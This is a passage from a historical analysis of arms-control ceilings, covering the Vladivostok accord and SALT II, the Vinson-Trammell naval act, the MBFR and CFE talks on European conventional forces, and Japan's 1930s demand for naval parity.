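Leon Sloss, a State Department official, assessed the Vladivostok accord soon after the summit. In *SALT Two*, Sloss (1978) compared the accord's ceiling of 2,400 delivery vehicles with the forces the two countries had.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Heavy bombers | 437 | 190 |
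| **Total** | **2,147** | **2,548** |
| Distance from 2,400 | 253 below | 148 above |

The Soviet Union would have to give up about 150 delivery vehicles, while the United States could add about 250. In a memoir reproduced by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Ford put the Soviet cut at about 300. That would imply a Soviet force of some 2,700, well above the other American counts of that force.

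The agreed ceiling of 2,400 was only 52 above the two forces' average of about 2,348. If both countries had built up or cut down to the limit, their combined force would have grown from 4,695 to 4,800, about 2 per cent. On this measure, the ceiling allowed very little overall growth and mainly allowed the United States to add roughly what the Soviet Union gave up.

The ceiling looks much looser when compared with American plans. Sloss's count of bombers included 40 in storage and 142 older B-52s that would be obsolete before 1986. According to the Department of Defense history, Kissinger told Ford that the American programme came to only 1,976 delivery vehicles: 1,000 ICBMs, 496 Poseidon and 240 Trident submarine missiles, and 240 B-1 bombers. That would leave the United States 424 below the ceiling by the mid-1980s. Kissinger thought that even reaching 2,200 would mean keeping obsolete weapons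 or buying extra new ones, and he considered both expensive and unnecessary.

The limit of 1,320 MIRVed missiles fitted the American programme almost exactly. The United States planned to have 550 Minuteman IIIs with MIRVs, along with the 496 Poseidons and 240 Tridents, for a total of 1,286, which was 34 below the limit. Sloss pointed out that the Navy could bring ten Trident submarines into service without the country having to retire any Poseidons or Minuteman IIIs.

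The Soviet Union had not yet deployed any MIRVs, so it had far more room. It could reach 1,320 by the end of 1985 by deploying about 120 MIRVed missiles a year. At the peak of the SS-9 and SS-11 programmes it had deployed 250 to 300 missiles a year, and those had needed new silos. The limit was probably below what Soviet industry could have achieved, but it still allowed a very large programme.

Both countries could also replace old weapons with new ones. A ceiling on numbers can therefore permit a great deal of building even when it leaves no room to increase the total. Sloss calculated that the United States might deploy as many as 665 new delivery vehicles during the agreement, of which only 250 would be additions. The Soviet Union could deploy more than 1,500 while reducing its total.

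### How the figure rose to 2,400

The United States had wanted a lower ceiling. Kissinger (1974) described the bargaining in *National Security Council Meeting*, a file of notes and minutes for 2 December. In October the Americans proposed 2,200 delivery vehicles and 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each side by 1985. The Soviet Union accepted the MIRV figure but asked for 2,400 delivery vehicles for itself and 2,200 for the United States. It also wanted British submarine missiles to count towards the American total.

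The Soviet Union held to 2,400 launchers, so equality required an American limit 200 above what the Americans had proposed. Kissinger did not think the Soviet Union could turn an extra 200 launchers into a meaningful strategic advantage, and he pressed for equal numbers mainly because he expected an unequal agreement to hurt Ford at home. Brezhnev was willing to grant the United States the right to 2,400 in 1985, but according to the Defense Department history he expected the Americans to agree not to use it. The higher American ceiling was therefore largely symbolic to the people who negotiated it.

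The Interim Agreement had avoided this problem in its submarine ceilings by requiring each launcher above a threshold to replace an old one. The Vladivostok ceiling had no such condition, so the United States could fill its 253 unused places without scrapping anything.

### A cap on the arms race

UPI's *Nuclear ceilings accepted* (1974) quoted Kissinger's first public claim, that the two countries had achieved "a cap on the arms race", provided that they could settle the remaining technical questions. A week later Ford dropped the condition. He announced the numbers and said that he and Brezhnev had "put a cap on the arms race", according to the White House transcript, *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States* (1974).

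When a reporter said that the pact allowed the nuclear buildup to continue, Ford replied, "This does not permit an agreed build-up." In the ordinary sense of "permit," he was wrong about the United States, which could add about 250 delivery vehicles to its existing force. He had a better argument when he compared the ceilings with what might have happened without them.

Kissinger's notes give the intelligence projections behind this comparison. Without an agreement, the most likely Soviet force was 2,600 launchers, including 1,950 with MIRVed missiles. The maximum was 3,300 launchers, including 3,100 with MIRVed missiles. Compared with the likely force, the ceilings would prevent 200 launchers, a reduction of only about 8 per cent, and 630 MIRVed missiles, a reduction of nearly a third.

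The officials knew the projections were uncertain. When Ford asked how much of the information he could release, CIA director William Colby warned that many of the figures were matters of judgment and "might be open to attack". Sloss doubted that either country would have gone far above 2,400. The new Soviet ICBMs seemed to be replacing older ones, and he saw no military reason for the Soviet Union to want many more than the 950 submarine missiles that the 1972 agreement already allowed.

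The administration also argued that a ceiling could restrain building even if nobody had planned to exceed it. An American planner who did not know how large the Soviet force would become might prepare for a worst case of 3,300 launchers. With the ceiling, the planner could prepare for 2,400, as long as the Soviet Union complied and the United States could verify that it had. The Soviet planner could do the same. A high limit might keep each country from buying some weapons that it would have bought only as insurance against the other.

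This is the best argument for a ceiling above existing forces, but it applies only to what the ceiling covers. Sloss observed that the worst cases people feared over the next decade concerned missile accuracy, anti-submarine warfare and the number of warheads per missile. The agreement limited none of these. Across 1,320 missiles, an uncertainty of two warheads per missile comes to 2,640 warheads, so planners would still have had much to worry about.

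Reporters raised the same difficulty with Ford. One asked how he could call the agreement a cap when it limited neither throw-weight nor the number of warheads on each missile. Ford answered that it capped delivery vehicles and MIRVed missiles, and that the United States could increase its throw-weight if its military wanted to. When the reporter asked whether that would not be an arms race, Ford called it an attempt to achieve equality.

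### Critics who wanted lower limits

The agreement disappointed many supporters of arms control. Doty (1975), in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, wrote that the ceilings allowed most of the weapons both countries were planning and would begin to matter only when the forces reached them. In the trade press, Aviation Week (1974) similarly wrote that both countries could do "pretty much what they already contemplated" in modernising their forces.

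The legal scholars Firmage and Henry were more alarmed in *Vladivostok and Beyond*. The Soviet Union had about 1,410 single-warhead missiles in silos that it could keep under the 1972 agreement. They calculated that it could have 6,700 or more warheads by 1985 if it replaced 1,320 of these missiles with larger MIRVed ones. The United States would then have to build bigger missiles or accept decisive inferiority. They wanted the two countries to reduce their land-based missiles in stages and eventually eliminate them.

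Firmage and Henry's forecast assumed that the Soviet Union would use its whole MIRV allowance on land-based missiles, leaving none for submarines. The pressure they described came mainly from the absence of a throw-weight limit, not from the unused American allowance under the 2,400 ceiling. Even with a ceiling of 1,700, the United States would have faced Soviet missiles much larger than its own. Firmage and Henry did not oppose all new weapons, since they favoured completing both the B-1 and Trident.

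Jackson attacked the agreement from the other direction. He had wanted the Soviet Union to come down to American levels. Earlier in 1974, Nixon had told him in *Letter From President Nixon to Senator Henry Jackson* that he too hoped for equivalence "at reduced levels of forces". According to Sloss, Jackson now suggested major changes to the provisional terms. Sceptics who shared Jackson's distrust of the Soviet Union thought that such high limits would encourage competition and that larger Soviet missiles would give Moscow an advantage under them.

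At the National Security Council meeting, Schlesinger complained that Jackson had always argued for equal aggregates "and you got that". The text of Jackson's amendment supported Schlesinger's point, but Jackson had never argued that any equal number would be acceptable.

The two groups of critics disagreed about whether arms control helped relations with the Soviet Union, but both thought the limits were too high and objected to the timetable. Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974) reproduces the joint statement, which set 1980 or 1981 as the latest start for talks on possible reductions after 1985. Press reports soon suggested that the governments had revised their written understanding to allow earlier talks, and Sloss thought the critics might deserve some of the credit.

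### Would a lower ceiling have been possible?

Sloss believed that the negotiators could have got somewhat lower figures, though nobody outside the talks could prove it. Kissinger insisted that they could not, arguing that a significantly lower MIRV limit would have endangered the Trident programme, and that the Soviet Union would accept fewer MIRVed missiles than the United States only in return for more launchers.

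The argument about Trident is weaker than it sounds, because the United States could have kept within a lower limit by retiring some Poseidons or Minuteman IIIs as the Tridents arrived. This would have been costly, but the United States could still have deployed the new submarines.

The Defense Department had prepared a more ambitious option, with a ceiling of 1,700 delivery vehicles. By Sloss's count, this would have required the Soviet Union to scrap nearly 850, while the United States would have eliminated some older weapons and continued its planned programmes. The Soviet Union would also have had to give up the SS-18. Brezhnev would have had little apparent reason to accept these terms.

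President Carter came to office wanting lower levels than those agreed at Vladivostok, but Brezhnev balked at discarding a package that had been so hard to negotiate, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. Brezhnev might have accepted a lower figure in 1974, before there was a package to defend. Still, his later reaction shows a risk of accepting a high ceiling for the time being, since the other party may treat it as settled.

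SALT II nevertheless lowered the eventual limit to 2,250, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This was slightly below the American total at the time and about 250 below the Soviet one. Ford's claim that his ceiling would provide a basis for later reductions therefore had some merit, although the reductions depended on a treaty that neither country ratified.

Sloss thought that limits as much as 25 per cent lower, or 1,800 delivery vehicles and 990 MIRVed missiles, would make little strategic difference. With six warheads on each of 990 missiles, the Soviet Union would have had 5,940 warheads, more than five for every American ICBM launcher. With or without the reduction, the silos would have been vulnerable and the submarines could have retaliated.

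The effect on spending would have been larger. A limit of 990 MIRVed missiles was 296 below the American plan, a gap bigger than the whole planned force of 240 Tridents. It was reasonable to call the difference small when judging the danger of war, but not when trying to cancel weapons.

### An obligation to keep up

A few hours before Ford's press conference, the National Security Council discussed how to defend the agreement. Kissinger said a ceiling of 2,400 was no different from one of 2,200, because each side could destroy the other many times over at any level. Schlesinger asked him not to say so in public, because the Defense Department was trying to get its budget through Congress and "if we tell them we have overkill, it won't help". Ford then said that, with the limit in place, the administration would have "to fight to keep our forces up to the agreed level".

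Kissinger agreed. He said that if Congress refused to pay for this, it would be "buying perceived inferiority". He also feared that the Soviet Union would stall the final treaty if it thought the United States had no chance of reaching the limits. Yet before the summit he had told Ford that the United States did not need to build even to 2,200. Soviet forces had not changed since then, but the United States could now fall short of an official number.

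That evening a reporter asked Ford whether he meant to stay below the ceiling or reach it. Ford said he would stay below it, as agreed, "but we do have an obligation to stay up to that ceiling". The agreement created no such obligation. Under the joint statement, both sides would be "entitled" to an agreed number of delivery vehicles. When another reporter asked how long strategic spending of about $18 billion a year would continue, Ford said it would continue until the two countries negotiated a reduction below 2,400 and 1,320.

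General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a similar case a few days later. According to The Press' *U.S. view of Vladivostok* (1974), he favoured building up American forces within the agreed limits while waiting for a mutual reduction.

These statements clearly show officials using the ceiling as a justification, treating a maximum as a minimum within days of agreeing on it. But they mostly used it to protect weapons they already wanted. Ford named the B-1 and Trident, which were in the programme before the summit, and expected the annual cost of strategic forces to stay about the same apart from inflation. He also said that spending would have had to rise substantially without the agreement.

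Sloss noticed that an equal ceiling could be more expensive for the side below it. The United States would have to build to reach 2,400, while the Soviet Union could reach it by cutting. The Soviet Union had more building to do under the MIRV limit, but the United States might also want larger missiles or safer ways of basing them. Sloss expected major opposition to such spending, given the mood in Congress.

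### What the two countries built

The United States and the Soviet Union declared the forces they held when they signed SALT II in June 1979. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) hosts the data.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles in Sloss's count | 2,147 | 2,548 |
| Delivery vehicles declared in June 1979 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Ceiling agreed at Vladivostok | 2,400 | 2,400 |
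| MIRVed missiles declared in June 1979 | 1,046 | 752 |
| MIRV ceiling agreed at Vladivostok | 1,320 | 1,320 |

The American total appears to have risen by 136. The country still had 1,054 ICBM launchers and 656 submarine launchers, so the whole increase was in bombers. It probably came from a change in counting, since the B-1 had been cancelled and the United States had no heavy bomber in regular production. Sloss had included only 40 bombers in storage, while Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US*, note that the arms agreements counted several hundred unused B-52s at an air base in Arizona.

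The United States thus left most of its headroom in delivery vehicles unused and filled the rest mostly with old aircraft. Its 1,046 MIRVed missiles were the Minuteman IIIs and Poseidons it had planned before the summit. There was pressure in speeches to match the Soviet total, but it led to no additional missile launchers in the first four and a half years.

The Soviet Union did not cut its delivery vehicles to 2,400 either. It exchanged old ICBMs for submarine missiles, as the 1972 agreement allowed, and its total fell by 44. The remaining cut was due only after SALT II came into force, which never happened. Both governments observed the treaty's terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but the Soviet Union still had about 2,500 delivery vehicles at the end of 1987.

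Warheads grew much faster than launchers. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), by the mid-1970s the United States had finished deploying the Minuteman III and had about 2,200 ICBM warheads, a number the Soviet Union had matched and was about to pass. According to Defense Department figures reprinted by Norris and Cochran, the Soviet total for all strategic warheads rose from 5,000 in January 1979 to 7,000 two years later, while the American total fell from 9,200 to 9,000. Norris and Cochran's own estimates are higher for both countries.

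The 1,320 limit permitted this Soviet growth, but there is little sign that the limit caused it. Soviet engineers were already testing MIRVs before the summit, and Sloss thought deployment was only months away. Kissinger told his colleagues that the Soviet Union's minimum programme was 1,000 MIRVed missiles in five years. By June 1979, about four and a half years after the summit, it had 752. It had added roughly 165 a year on average, more than the 120 a year it needed to reach the limit by 1986, but fewer than Soviet planners had apparently intended.

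Sloss had even suggested that the agreement might slow the Soviet programme. It gave the Soviet Union formal equality in MIRVed missiles years before it could have caught up, so Moscow had less reason to hurry. The declared Soviet total did rise by only 48 between November 1978 and June 1979, or about 75 a year. But seven months is too short to tell a change of policy from an ordinary delay.

The Defense Department history reports a common criticism that the SALT ceilings permitted more delivery vehicles and that the freedom to add MIRVs and modernise made the arms race worse. The record supports the complaint about MIRVs much better than the one about delivery vehicles. Even if the ceilings had been set exactly at existing launcher totals, both countries could have added thousands of warheads, as the Interim Agreement had already shown.

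The United States might also have built more without a treaty than it did under the ceiling. In August 1975, when the talks had stalled, Schlesinger sent Ford a list of steps to take if they failed. He wanted an extra $3 billion in the 1977 budget, two-thirds of it for strategic forces, along with faster production of the B-1 and more than the planned 550 Minuteman IIIs. Schlesinger had an interest in a larger budget, and Congress might have refused. But his proposal is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ceiling itself was driving demand for weapons.

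### The American navy below its treaty limits

The U.S. Navy had been in a similar position in the early 1930s. The treaties of 1922 and 1930 gave the United States equality with Britain, but its fleet was below the strength they allowed. The United States had been free to build more aircraft carriers since 1922. The London treaty of 1930 added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines that also left room for new American ships. But the treaties banned most new construction of capital ships.

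Congress responded in March 1934 with the Vinson-Trammell Act, which approved building the navy up to the treaty limits. In *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*, Roosevelt (1934) tried to calm public concern by saying that it was "not a law for the construction of a single additional United States warship". The act authorised building over several years but appropriated no money.

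Some citizens were not reassured, and the Congressional Record (1934) lists a petition against the "Vinson naval construction bill" from residents of Great Barrington, Massachusetts. Their concern was reasonable, since Congress usually authorises only ships it is considering buying. But Roosevelt was right that the authorisation did not fund them.

Congress could adopt the treaty limits, which other governments had already accepted, as its building target. It therefore did not have to decide how large a navy the country needed, the question Hughes had avoided in 1921. Roosevelt described the goal as building "up to and not beyond" treaty strength, a phrase that supporters of a larger navy and supporters of limitation could both cite. He hoped that the next naval conference, due in 1935, would extend the limits and agree on further reductions.

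The treaty limits clearly helped to justify the act, but they do not explain its timing well, because the United States had left much of its carrier allowance unused for twelve years and its newer allowances unused for nearly four. Something else must have changed by 1934. Japan was turning against the treaty ratio, and an American government worried about Japan would have wanted more ships even if no treaty had specified how many, and might have chosen a higher number without the treaties.

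Roosevelt said that carrying out the policy depended on "the action of future Congresses". Later Congresses paid to build the fleet up to its treaty limits, but Congresses in the 1970s did not buy the additional missile launchers that the Vladivostok accord would have allowed.

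## Equal percentage cuts or a common ceiling: conventional forces in Europe

Two years after the Jackson Amendment, the Soviet Union accepted equal totals for long-range missiles and bombers. It took much longer to accept them for soldiers and tanks in Europe. On 30 October 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR). The talks covered forces in West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The Pact had more troops in this area. NATO wanted both alliances to reduce to the same number, while the Pact wanted both to cut by the same percentage.

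Neither alliance urgently needed an agreement. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) explains that the Nixon administration wanted talks partly as an argument against senators who were pressing it to bring American troops home. The Soviet Union took part because the West would not otherwise attend a European security conference that Moscow wanted. The talks lasted until 1989 and produced no treaty.

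### The two proposals

NATO's *Alliance Approach to Negotiations on MBFR* (1973) called for a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops. NATO would cut by no more than 10 per cent, and the Warsaw Pact would come down to NATO's new level. The Pact proposed that both sides cut by about 17 per cent in three annual stages, and wanted to include air and nuclear forces. The table applies both plans to the ground troops in the West's 1973 count.

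| | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Pact lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops in 1973 | 925,000 | 777,000 | 148,000 |
| Cut under NATO's plan | 225,000 (24%) | 77,000 (10%) | |
| Troops left | 700,000 | 700,000 | 0 |
| Cut under the Pact's plan | 157,000 (17%) | 132,000 (17%) | |
| Troops left | 768,000 | 645,000 | 123,000 |

The plans would have removed about the same number of soldiers in total, 302,000 under NATO's and 289,000 under the Pact's. But the Pact would have made three-quarters of the cuts under NATO's plan and only slightly more than half under its own, so its own plan would have preserved most of its lead.

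NATO used equal percentages where they suited it. The first phase of its plan covered only American and Soviet troops and cut each contingent by 15 per cent. The Soviet contingent was more than twice as large, so it would lose 68,000 soldiers and the American contingent 29,000. The Soviet soldiers would leave as a complete tank army with 1,700 tanks, while the Americans could store their heavy equipment in Western Europe.

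Kissinger doubted that this would work. According to an *Editorial Note* on the summer of 1973 in the State Department's published records, he told his staff that nobody could expect Moscow to withdraw an entire tank army in return for 29,000 Americans. One of them replied, "We can ask." On 4 October, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would reject a common ceiling as the goal, but NATO adopted the plan twelve days later.

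### Two ideas of a fair cut

In a letter to Kissinger in September 1973, the Soviet government called equal percentage cuts "a just and realistic approach" and said that reductions should not upset the existing balance of forces. In Vienna, the Warsaw Pact's delegates claimed that the alliances were already equal and that NATO's demand for unequal cuts was therefore an attempt to gain an advantage.

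These arguments are hard to reconcile. If the forces had been equal, a common ceiling would have required no larger cuts from the Pact than from NATO, and the Pact could have accepted one immediately. A government can argue for preserving the balance even when forces are unequal, because it may think that an unequal balance has kept the peace, but this argument gives the weaker side no reason to agree.

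Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt pointed out that cuts of equal percentages and cuts of equal numbers would both hurt the side that started with fewer troops. Schlesinger complained in 1974 that the Soviet Union habitually built up a superior force and then offered to remove units one for one. He argued that its larger deployments called for larger cuts. Geography strengthened his case, because a Soviet division that withdrew to the western Soviet Union could return much faster than an American division could cross the Atlantic. Some Western critics therefore thought that even a common ceiling favoured the Pact.

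NATO's idea of equality was also selective. Its plan left out nuclear weapons and aircraft, and the allies agreed that they would not necessarily seek parity in heavy weapons. This was a large omission, since the Pact had only about 20 per cent more ground troops in Central Europe but twice as many tanks, 18,400 to NATO's 9,000 (CIA 1976). The Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms* later argued that the negotiators had counted the wrong thing, since tanks and aircraft made the balance more dangerous than manpower did.

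In December 1975, NATO tried to improve its offer with an offsetting asymmetry. If the Pact accepted the Western plan, the United States would withdraw 1,000 nuclear warheads, 54 F-4 aircraft and 36 Pershing missile launchers. Brezhnev welcomed the inclusion of nuclear weapons but still rejected the plan. The Americans were not offering much that they valued. Schlesinger had told Kissinger that the United States had 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe and did not know what to do with some of them.

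The alliances also disagreed about whether a ceiling should apply to an alliance or to each country in it. The Pact feared that West Germany, which supplied nearly half of NATO's troops in the area, would enlarge its army if Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands reduced theirs. It therefore wanted national ceilings, whereas NATO wanted its members to be able to make up for one another's cuts. In 1979, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, suggested that no country should provide more than half of its alliance's forces. The Pact proposed a similar rule the following year, so this dispute proved easier to narrow than the one about numbers.

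### Counting soldiers

In July 1973, two of Kissinger's aides warned him that the West's own data were "turning to jelly". The CIA had just found at least 70,000 more Soviet ground troops in the area, which raised its estimate from 390,000 to 460,000. One American option would have set an equal limit on the foreign troops that each alliance stationed there. The new estimate raised the Soviet cut required under this option from 83,000 to 153,000, compared with an American cut of 34,000, and the aides called the proposal ridiculous.

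In December, a memorandum from CIA (1973) raised the estimate of all Pact military personnel in the area from 1,040,000 to about 1,130,000. Nearly all of the increase was in air and air-defence forces, though the analysts had trouble deciding which service some of the troops belonged to.

The Pact gave no figures of its own until June 1976, when it declared 805,000 ground troops. Western estimates were more than 150,000 higher. As Brady shows, the cuts needed to reach the proposed ceiling of 700,000 depended heavily on which count was used. The Pact would have had to remove 105,000 soldiers by the Eastern count and more than 260,000 by the Western count.

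NATO had to remove about 91,000 soldiers under either count. If the Eastern figures were right, the common ceiling meant a cut of 13 per cent for the Pact and almost 12 per cent for NATO, which was close to the equal percentage cut the Pact had wanted from the start. In June 1978, the Pact accepted the common ceiling on condition that the West accept its figures. By the Western count, the Pact could then have removed 105,000 soldiers and still had more than 855,000. The two sides had agreed on the rule, but their original disagreement remained in full as a dispute over how many soldiers the Pact had to begin with.

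The two sides counted ground soldiers differently, so the gap did not necessarily mean that anyone was lying. The West counted everyone in an army uniform, while the East counted those who did jobs that ground forces normally did. This may account for much of the gap, but the negotiators never established how much. The West asked for figures on individual divisions to find out. The East replied that the West was gathering intelligence and that the West could not promise the next set of figures would settle the matter. When both sides updated their data in 1980, the gap was still about 150,000.

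In principle, a common ceiling of 700,000 soldiers does not require an agreed baseline, because inspectors could count the soldiers who remained, whatever number each side started with. But soldiers are hard to count from satellites, and for years the Pact insisted that satellites were enough and that inspection was an excuse for spying. Without a reliable count after the cuts, NATO needed to know how many soldiers the Pact had at the start and how many had left, so the argument about data was largely about verification.

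The proposals shrank as the talks went on. In 1979, NATO suggested an initial withdrawal of 13,000 American and 30,000 Soviet troops. In July 1986, the White House complained that the Pact had not responded constructively even though NATO had accepted the East's framework of small initial cuts followed by a promise not to increase forces (Reagan Library, 1986). By 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Force Reduction Talks Resume in Vienna*, both sides thought they could reach only a first agreement involving fewer than 20,000 troops.

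### Gorbachev accepts unequal cuts

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, first accepted unequal cuts in nuclear missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. This left both with an equal ceiling of zero, which is easier to verify than a higher one because even a single missile is a violation.

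In the spring of 1987, Gorbachev and his allies began to say publicly that whichever side had more of a weapon should make the larger cut. Soviet commanders were less enthusiastic. According to the *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting*, Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues in July 1988 that the Pact had about 30,000 more tanks than NATO. But he said that NATO's tanks were better and that its helicopters and anti-tank weapons made up the difference. He objected that the United States demanded a one-sided correction in land forces while refusing to discuss inequalities in attack aircraft, helicopters and fleets. He still wanted the Pact to publish accurate figures, because Western intelligence already knew them to within about 1,000 tanks and would expose any deception.

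In December 1988, Gorbachev went further and told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men and remove 10,000 tanks from its forces in Europe, without asking NATO for anything in return. The Pact published its data the following month, and Air & Space Forces Magazine set them beside NATO's figures. The last column gives the limit each alliance accepted in 1990.

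| | Pact, by NATO's count | NATO, by NATO's count | Pact, by the Pact's count | NATO, by the Pact's count | 1990 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 51,500 | 16,424 | 59,470 | 30,690 | 20,000 |
| Armoured vehicles | 56,100 | 23,340 | 70,330 | 46,900 | 30,000 |
| Artillery | 43,400 | 14,458 | 71,560 | 57,060 | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 8,250 | 3,977 | 7,876 | 7,130 | 6,800 |
| Helicopters | 3,700 | 2,419 | 2,785 | 5,270 | 2,000 |

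The Pact still claimed "rough parity" overall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. But its count of its own tanks was now higher than NATO's count of them. The two sides disagreed mainly about NATO's forces, partly because they treated stored equipment differently. Both counts showed the Pact ahead by about 30,000 tanks or somewhat more, so nobody could argue that equal limits would require equal cuts. The Vienna delegates had also argued about troop numbers since 1973, and the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* cited an independent estimate that NATO had slightly more soldiers.

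New talks on conventional armed forces in Europe opened in Vienna in March 1989 and covered the continent from the Atlantic to the Urals. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed equal limits 10 to 15 per cent below the lower of the two alliances' holdings. NATO had proposed a similar common ceiling for soldiers in 1973, set at 700,000, about 10 per cent below its own strength.

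The two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) on 19 November 1990. At signature, the Eastern countries declared about 33,000 tanks and NATO about 25,000, including some that reunified Germany had inherited from the East German army. To meet the treaty's limits, the East had to remove about 13,000 tanks and 13,000 armoured vehicles, and NATO about 5,000 tanks and 4,000 armoured vehicles. The East also had to remove about 6,000 artillery pieces and 1,600 aircraft, while NATO was already close to the artillery limit and below the aircraft limit. Neither side exceeded the helicopter limit.

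These cuts were much smaller than the 1989 figures implied. The Heritage Foundation's *A U.S. Agenda for the Conventional Forces Reduction Talks* had predicted that the Pact would dismantle more than 30,000 tanks. But before the signing, the Soviet Union moved more than 16,000 tanks east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. The limits ended the Soviet lead in Europe, but the Soviet army kept many of the tanks.

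### Why the Soviet Union gave up its lead

A plausible explanation is that a leading party accepts equal ceilings once its lead has become a burden or useless. The Soviet lead was certainly a burden. Yazov told the other ministers that 2 per cent of the Soviet population was under arms, compared with 1 per cent in other countries. The lead was probably also losing its military value. The political scientist Christoph Bluth finds from Eastern archives that Soviet military leaders thought the conventional balance was shifting towards the West in the 1980s.

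But a general who thinks his tanks are becoming less effective may want to keep more of them. Yazov treated the extra tanks as compensation for Western advantages, which gave him a reason to refuse equal tank limits unless NATO gave something up. The army's behaviour also suggests it still valued the equipment. Besides moving tanks beyond the Urals, the Soviet Union claimed that three of its motorised rifle divisions now belonged to the coastal defence forces and were exempt from the treaty. It backed down in 1991.

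The rival explanation is that the Soviet Union accepted equal limits because of political change in Moscow. The best evidence for this is the timing. The Soviet Union had paid for its large army throughout the 1970s without accepting the Western count or the cuts that went with it. It changed its position between 1987 and early 1989, under a new leader and before the Berlin Wall fell. The collapse of the communist governments in Eastern Europe therefore cannot explain why Gorbachev accepted equal limits, although it helps explain why he kept to them. By the time of the signing, the Warsaw Pact was falling apart, and the Soviet Union would soon face NATO without dependable allies. A separate rule limited any single country to 13,300 tanks, while NATO as a whole was entitled to 20,000.

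A change of leader alone was not enough, since Gorbachev had been in office for more than a year when the White House complained about the Pact's stubbornness in 1986. The two explanations overlap, because a lead's usefulness depends on what a government wants to do with it. Soviet troops in Eastern Europe faced NATO and also kept communist governments in power, as they had in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. The American intelligence estimate of October 1973 had judged that Soviet leaders would not let better relations with the West weaken this control. Once Gorbachev decided not to use force to preserve those governments, much of the army in Eastern Europe lost its purpose.

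The missile treaty suggests another condition, that the weaker side have something to trade. The Soviet Union rejected a ban on intermediate-range missiles in 1981, when the United States had none in Europe. After American missiles began to arrive in 1983, a ban would also remove a threat to Soviet territory. But this cannot be a general requirement, because NATO obtained equal limits on tanks without ever trying to match the Pact's.

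The earlier cases mostly fit the explanation based on cost and usefulness. Britain accepted naval parity with the United States in 1922 because it expected to lose a building race, and it reached that conclusion without a political revolution. In SALT II, the Soviet Union gave up its larger launcher total, which added little to what its forces could do, but kept its heavy missiles, which were useful and already paid for. But outsiders can easily call a lead useless after a government has given it up. The Soviet lead in Central Europe was already expensive in 1973, and American analysts correctly predicted that Moscow would keep it. They got this right because they asked what Soviet leaders wanted the lead for.

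## States that start behind: Japan, Germany and China

In Vienna, NATO had difficulty getting the stronger side to reduce its forces. A state that starts behind, by contrast, objects that a ratio based on one day's count of ships fixes its rank for as long as the treaty lasts, in a form any newspaper reader can understand.

This complaint is partly about weapons and partly about status. A state that fears losing a war needs a larger force or a rival with a smaller one, but a state that resents its rank might settle for an equal right it does not use, as the United States largely did under the Vladivostok ceiling. Governments tend to make both complaints at once, so it is hard to tell which remedy would satisfy them.

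### From 60 per cent to parity

In 1921 the Japanese navy had wanted 70 per cent of American strength, and it sought that ratio again when the naval powers prepared to limit their smaller warships. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, the cabinet of Hamaguchi Osachi resolved in November 1929 to demand 70 per cent of American tonnage in these ships overall, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and Japan's existing 78,000 tons of submarines. The United States objected strongly.

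The London treaty of April 1930 allowed Japan 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers, 60 per cent of America's 180,000. Japan received about 70 per cent of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers, and the same submarine limit as the United States, 52,700 tons. Altogether it could have 367,050 tons, or 69.75 per cent of America's 526,200. Hamaguchi had wanted 70 per cent overall and came within a quarter of a point of it, but many naval officers were furious.

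The Japanese had a point about heavy cruisers. In 1921 Hughes had defended the 60 per cent ratio as a count of existing ships. By early 1930 Japan had finished more heavy cruisers than the United States, but the Americans still wanted to apply the old ratio to this class. This is the best evidence for the Japanese complaint that the ratio had become a mark of rank, because the Americans wanted to keep it even where the method that produced it would have given a different result.

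An ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi that November, and he died of his wounds the following year. Over the next few years the navy retired many of the officers who had supported the treaties. By September 1934, according to The World War II Multimedia Database, the American naval attaché in Tokyo was warning Washington that Japan would demand equality with Britain and the United States. He expected Japan to denounce the Washington Treaty before the end of the year in preparation for that demand.

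On 24 October, Japanese delegates in London demanded a "common upper limit", a single tonnage that no navy could exceed. Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, refused to concede equality to Yamamoto Isoroku, the Japanese admiral at the talks, according to United Press Association's *NAVAL TALKS IN LONDON*. On 29 December Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, so the limits would end on 31 December 1936.

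A full naval conference opened in London in December 1935. On 15 January 1936 Admiral Nagano Osami explained the proposal again, the other delegations rejected it, and Japan withdrew. Its spokesman blamed "the adamant opposition of the other delegates", in the words of Press Association's *JAPAN WITHDRAWS*.

### What a common upper limit would have done

Davis summarised Japan's plan in a statement that he cabled to Washington that day (*500.A15A5/618*). Japan hoped for a limit so low that it would have to make substantial reductions itself, so it was not simply asking to build up to the American level. The larger navies would have to scrap many more ships, and any navy below the limit could build up to it.

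A common limit of 250,000 tons would have lowered the Washington battleship ceilings by 65,000 tons for Japan and by 275,000 tons each for Britain and the United States. Japan could fairly call this disarmament, but it could also expect to end up with a fleet as large as America's after giving up about a quarter as much tonnage.

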